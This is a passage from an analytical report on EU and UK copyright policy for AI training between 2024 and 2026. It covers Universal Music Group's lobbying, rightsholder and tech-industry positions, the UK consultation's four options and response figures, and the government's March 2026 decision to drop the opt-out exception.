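Rightsholder groups rejected the third draft of the code in a joint statement on 28 March 2025, arguing that its standards were too low to help them enforce their rights. They were also dissatisfied with the final documents. IFPI, the record companies' global trade body, issued *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) on 30 July. The statement's 40 signatories included ICMP, the independent labels' association IMPALA, musicians' and actors' unions, and groups representing newspapers, film producers and literary translators.

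The signatories complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI companies. They denied that the code struck a fair balance, or that the template would give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training. They called the outcome "a betrayal" of the Act's objectives, asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and urged the Parliament and member states to challenge how it was produced. The complaint about the template is well founded if transparency means being able to identify individual works. The criticism of the code is harder to assess, because the July statement does not single out any of its commitments.

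Technology companies think the rules already require enough. CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026), a submission from their trade body, argues that further reporting duties would overlap with the AI Act, expose trade secrets and threaten model security. It also opposes a "presumption of use", under which a court would assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. CCIA Europe calls the presumption technically impossible to implement and expects it to cause excessive litigation. However, a presumption would directly address copyright owners' lack of evidence that developers used their works.

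CCIA Europe argues more convincingly that developers need to know about opt-outs well in advance, because choosing data and training a model often takes a year or more and they cannot easily change the dataset partway through. The submission also cites research in which models trained only on public-domain data lost half their performance on complex reasoning. This is weak evidence against UMG's position, because UMG wants developers to license copyrighted works, not avoid them.

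The two sides also disagree about training abroad. CCIA Europe maintains that copyright is strictly territorial, so EU law cannot govern copying in California, for example. If that is right, a developer could avoid a European opt-out by training elsewhere. The Munich court did take jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States, but Music Business Worldwide notes that the court did so under German law governing collecting societies. UMG is not a collecting society, so it may not be able to rely on the same law.

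### Universal's own part in Brussels

UMG did not sign the July statement in its own name, but it belongs to IFPI and works with ICMP, so the statement is evidence of what its trade bodies wanted. UMG has no known submission of its own on the code or the template.

There is better evidence that UMG lobbied on the Act. LobbyFacts' *Universal Music Group NV*, which republishes data from the EU's Transparency Register, lists the AI Act among the main EU files that UMG said it targeted. UMG declared EU lobbying costs of €200,000 to €299,999 for 2023, and six lobbyists who each spent a quarter of their time on the work. On 12 May 2023 it met Werner Stengg, from the cabinet of Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, to discuss "AI Act, copyright". The register does not record what UMG asked for. Two months after the meeting, Harleston praised the draft Act's transparency rules to the US Senate.

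That was UMG's only listed high-level Commission meeting on AI up to the end of 2024. Of the 36 meetings listed since late 2014, 34 took place between 2015 and 2017, when the EU was preparing and negotiating the copyright directive. UMG may have relied more on its trade bodies for the AI Act. It may also have met junior officials, whose meetings the Commission did not publish.

During the dispute over the code, Olivier Nusse, chief executive of Universal Music France, joined a creative-industry event at the European Parliament on 20 May 2025. IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that responsible AI "serves artists and does not replace them", and that songs made by AI without creative input should get no intellectual property protection. The event was about transparency and consent, but he does not mention the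 code or the template in the quoted remarks.

### The 2026 review

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to adopt a resolution declaring current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI, according to the Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution called for more transparency and fair payment, but it does not bind the Commission. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reported that industry groups warned such rules could impose crippling burdens on European developers.

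In its reply, the Commission promised to examine the mining exception as part of a wider review of the 2019 directive, and to consider further ways for copyright owners to get information. It was also finishing a study of a central opt-out registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from the content. A developer could check a recording against the registry wherever the file came from. The registry would meet UMG's practical objection to opt-outs, but not its objection in principle.

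The Commission opened a call for evidence in May 2026 and received 432 responses. No response from UMG has come to light, though the 432 may include one. A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November and covered the use of copyrighted content in AI, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. Initiative Urheberrecht, a coalition of German creators' groups, expected a legislative proposal in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026).

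Two weeks after it closed, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new legislation to protect copyright in the age of AI, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported.

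## The UK proposal for an exception with an opt-out, 2024 to 2026

The UK left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive's exception for commercial data mining. Since 2014, UK law has let people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that downloads a pop single in London to train a commercial music generator therefore needs licences from both the label and the publisher. A separate exception for temporary copies, such as those in a browser cache, is unlikely to help, because it covers only copies that are transient or incidental and have no independent economic significance.

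In 2022, the government proposed letting anyone mine works they could lawfully access, for any purpose and with no opt-out. Music companies and other copyright owners objected, and ministers abandoned the plan in early 2023. Harleston cited that decision to the US Senate in July 2023.

However, UK copyright does not apply to training abroad, and the large AI firms told the government that they train their main models there, usually in the United States. UK copyright can still matter when someone brings the finished model into Britain. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of protected works. The court found none in Stable Diffusion, and its interpretation of the law is under appeal. A model that had memorised hit songs might be an infringing copy.

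### The four options

The new Labour government consulted on the question from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It had three aims, which it repeated in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Copyright owners should be able to control and charge for the use of their work, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of online material, and developers should be more open about what they train on. It offered four options:

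- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad mining exception with few or no restrictions.
- Option 3: create a mining exception that owners can opt out of, with transparency measures.

The government preferred option 3 because it would contribute to each aim. It would also bring the UK closer to EU law, although ministers wanted to be clearer than the EU about which opt-outs count. The exception would cover only works that the developer could lawfully access, and only copying for analysis, so a service that gave users a recognisable copy of a song could still infringe.

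An opt-out that works well for owners leaves developers less material to use without a licence. If most record companies opt out, a developer who wants popular music needs licences, much as it does now. If opting out is too difficult, the developer gets the music free, and labels trying to sell licences are, in owners' words, "competing with free". Several large AI developers opposed option 3 because they expected many owners to opt out, and they generally preferred option 2. The exception could still have helped with material that nobody bothers to reserve, such as old forum posts, but this is of little use for building a music generator.

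### What Universal did in its own name

The culture department's register of meetings, DCMS (2025), shows that UMG met the minister Chris Bryant on 25 November 2024, before the consultation opened, to discuss streaming, AI and the industry's growth. Bryant met Sony and Warner separately that month on the same subjects. On 19 December, two days after the consultation began, all three companies joined the BPI, UK Music and other music bodies to discuss it with him. The department did not publish what was argued at these meetings.

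UMG met Bryant again on 20 June 2025, but DCMS (2025) lists the subject as creator remuneration. That December, UMG attended an officials' roundtable on licensing alongside Amazon, Getty Images and the Musicians' Union, according to the UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025). No consultation response or evidence to Parliament in UMG's own name has been found, though UMG may have sent a response that is not public.

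Universal's public statements came from its chief executive, Lucian Grainge. In mid-February 2025, he backed a *Daily Mail* campaign against the proposal. Music Business Worldwide's *Major record company bosses back campaign against UK AI copyright proposal* quotes him as saying that the UK stood "at a decisive crossroads" and that its intellectual property was the source of its "tremendous soft power". He did not mention the exception, the opt-out or licensing in the quoted remarks. Sony's Rob Stringer called for the existing copyright model to stay. Of the three, only Warner's Robert Kyncl named the exception, which he said would undermine the ability of artists and songwriters to control their work and earn a living from it.

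After the consultation closed, Grainge wrote an article for *The Times*. More than 1,000 artists, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, had just released a silent album in protest at the proposal, and he called the album "a warning against the impact of unchecked AI on the creative arts". In the passages quoted in Billboard Philippines' *Universal Music Group CEO Lucian Grainge Sounds Alarm on AI Copyright Rules*, he asked who would win or lose "if we change the rules of the game". He also praised AI's potential in medicine and art, and called for "appropriate guardrails". He made no specific request about the opt-out in those passages.

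UMG almost certainly wanted the UK to reject an opt-out, since it had told the US Copyright Office that it was "adamantly opposed" to one. It gave the Office 99 pages of argument, but its known public case in Britain consists of a short statement and a newspaper article.

### UK Music's objections

Trade bodies made the detailed case against the proposal. UK Music's ten members include the BPI, which represents record companies, and the Musicians' Union. These two often disagree about how labels should share their income, so UK Music's opposition reflects fairly broad agreement within the industry. UK Music supported option 1 and told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". It predicted that option 3 would cost the industry millions in licensing revenue.

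UK Music's chief executive, Tom Kiehl, gave evidence to the House of Lords on 4 November (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Like UMG in Washington, he objected that owners have little control over "downstream copies" of their songs on other sites. He added that about 70% of people who work in music are freelance or self-employed. They would find an opt-out much harder to manage than UMG would, since UMG has lawyers and already uses an opt-out in the EU.

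Kiehl also cited a forecast by collecting societies that revenues could fall 24% by 2028 "if things carry on as they are". The forecast is weak evidence against the exception, because it describes how AI might affect musicians' income without the exception.

### The argument about competitiveness

Supporters of an exception argued that Britain was losing AI development to countries with looser rules. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, wanted a broad exception. She told peers that licensing deals were mostly between large publishers and large model developers, for undisclosed sums that British start-ups could not afford. Her organisation had told the government that developers would train on British material whether or not the rights holders opted out, and that the UK would miss "the economic upside".

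Antony Walker of techUK, the technology industry's main British trade body, still defended option 3 in December 2025. He thought an exception, an opt-out and transparency would together create a market, because copyright owners could state their terms and developers would know whom to approach. Some of techUK's members had called option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to compete.

Matthew Sinclair gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December for the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large technology companies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He cited a CCIA-commissioned study that estimated a mining exception was worth 20% to 40% of expected AI investment in the UK, or about £1 billion to £2 billion a year. He also argued that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, each of which adds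 almost nothing to a model.

Two think tanks published similar arguments. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* says copyright has to change with technology, as it did after the printing press and the internet. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the institute also argues that scattered ownership makes it very difficult to license everything. Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a column that gives its author's view and not necessarily the think tank's, calls the UK's rules outdated and a threat to the country's hopes of becoming an "AI superpower".

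As in the American debate, the argument about scattered ownership is much stronger for web pages than for hit records. The argument about location is weaker than it looks, since the government concluded in 2026 that an opt-out exception might not determine where many firms train. Energy, computing power and foreign copyright law also affect that choice. A company already training in California under a fair-use defence would gain little by moving to a country where copyright owners can opt out.

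Smaller British firms had more at stake. Many of them fine-tune models built abroad, training them further on specialist data, and they are less able to do this overseas. But such data is often not freely available online, so they might have needed licences anyway.

Like Suno and Udio, Sinclair compared training to human learning, which he said copyright has never restricted. Viscount Colville, a peer who works in television, replied that developers make copies to build their datasets. Sinclair agreed and said this was why people thought a mining exception was necessary. His concession supports the music industry's reading of current UK law, but it doesn't settle whether Parliament should change that law. Lord Knight, like Harleston, said that somebody usually pays for the material people learn from.

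The music industry's side also pointed to the size of the creative sector. Music Week's *UK Music welcomes House Of Lords report highlighting 'clear and present danger'* reports the Lords committee's finding that the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023, against £12 billion from AI in 2024. This comparison explains why ministers could not ignore the creative industries, but it doesn't measure how much each sector would gain or lose from the proposal. The government said in 2026 that the evidence was too limited to tell.

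### A third position

The CREATe centre at the University of Glasgow, which studies copyright and the creative economy, rejected the opt-out but wanted a wider exception for research. It argued in *Copyright and AI* (2025) that an opt-out would be technically difficult to implement and would raise costs. It also told the government that the existing exception can cover some AI training but not a model's whole life cycle, which leaves researchers unsure of what they may do.

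A university team might lawfully train a model for a non-commercial study, for example, and then find that it needs new permissions before a company can use the model. Copyright owners worry instead that a company could use such a model without a licence. The journal publisher RELX asked the government to make clear that commercial use requires licences. A research exception would threaten UMG much less than option 3 if it excluded commercial music generators, but much would depend on how the law treated a model that was developed in a university and later used in a commercial product.

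### What the responses show

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. In December 2025, it published a progress statement, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a breakdown of the preferred options that covered only the online responses. It added the preferences in the emails for its March 2026 report, which changed the figures:

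| Option | Online responses only (December 2025) | Including emails (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

The first set of figures spread quickly. In Record of the Day's *UK Music Chief Executive response to Government AI & Copyright Statement*, Kiehl said that only 3% of "the 11,500 respondents" backed the exception and that 95% supported licensing. The 95% came from the online responses alone, and options 0 and 1 together had 91% support when the emails were included.

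People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't measure British public opinion. Those who feared for their income had more reason to respond than occasional chatbot users. Campaigners also circulated template answers, and officials counted each copy as a separate response. Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries.

The consultation is mainly useful as evidence of how organised the opposition was and of people's reasons. Many who chose option 1 were content with existing copyright law and wanted transparency rules to help them enforce it, so the 81% does not show that a majority wanted to rewrite the law. Option 3 had few enthusiastic supporters. Creators thought it gave away their work, and some developers and researchers thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries.

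### How the government dropped the proposal

In January 2025, while the consultation was open, the House of Lords voted 145 to 126 for amendments on AI and copyright to a bill on the use of data. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the Lords, led the attempt to use the bill to impose copyright and transparency duties on AI companies, but ministers blocked it. The two Houses eventually settled on a duty to report. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development by 18 March 2026, as Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains.

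Ministers were already softening their position on option 3, although the Act did not require them to abandon it. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, promised the music industry that the government would not go ahead with a plan that failed the creative industries, according to UK Music's *Culture Secretary says government will not press ahead with copyright law shake-up*. In November 2025, the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she and Nandy were "resetting the discussion" (Complete Music Update's *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025)).

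The Lords committee published its conclusions on 6 March 2026. It blamed creators' difficulties on unlicensed copying and a lack of transparency, and did not think the copyright framework was outdated, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). It called weakening copyright at the expense of the creative industries a "poor bet". It wanted the government to rule out a copyright exception for commercial text and data mining and require large developers to tell regulators what data they had acquired and how they had used it.

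On 18 March, the government dropped option 3 without choosing a replacement. Kendall said in the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026) that the government "no longer has a preferred option". It cited opposition to the proposal, gaps in the evidence and unresolved court cases abroad, and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its aims. It did not rule out a future exception, although the Lords committee had asked it to.

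The government also declined to apply UK copyright law to models trained abroad. Some copyright owners had wanted developers to comply with UK rules before selling such models in Britain. The government feared that some developers would withdraw their products instead, which would hurt the many British companies that build on them. This limits the value of the result for UMG, because developers still need a licence to copy its records in the UK, but most large developers do not copy them there.

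Two other proposals were closer to what UMG had sought in the United States. The government planned to consult on digital replicas and consider a new personality right. It also proposed to end the UK's unusual copyright protection for works generated by a computer without a human author, while keeping protection for works made with AI's help.

### How much credit Universal can take

UMG was one of many campaigners. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *written evidence (AIC0001)* describes a group of more than 70 copyright owners, AI businesses and creative organisations. Newspapers ran their own campaign, Make It Fair. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* criticised it, arguing that licence payments would be too small to sustain creators. In May 2025, more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to the prime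 minister that Kidron coordinated, according to MediaWrites' *Sound Check*.

Complete Music Update's *Cautious welcome for UK government's latest AI copyright stance* attributes the reversal to protests and "relentless lobbying" by music and the wider creative industries. That seems right, but no public evidence shows how much UMG contributed. UMG met Bryant in November 2024, yet three weeks later the government announced option 3 as its preference. Grainge's support probably helped show that the industry was united, but Sony and Warner supported the same campaign, and Kyncl addressed the exception more directly. UMG may have done more in private or through the BPI, but the proposal would very likely have met fierce opposition even without UMG.

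### Since March 2026

UK Music welcomed the decision but warned in its *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* that ministers had dropped a bad plan and not yet produced a good replacement. The government told the Lords committee in May that current law required licences, but did not commit to new legislation. It accepted that transparency would help owners but worried that new duties could be costly for small companies or push training overseas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

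On 27 August, the government gave a similar answer to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used to train AI. It promised only to look at best practice, as part of the review of creators' control it had announced in March.

By the autumn, the programme appeared to be behind schedule. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister Ian Murray. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments. She also asked when the government would begin its consultation on digital replicas, which had been due that summer, and when it would publish its review of creators' control. Her other questions were about the labelling taskforce, collective licensing and the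 place of copyright in the government's AI strategy. She requested answers by 30 October, but no public reply had been found by early December.
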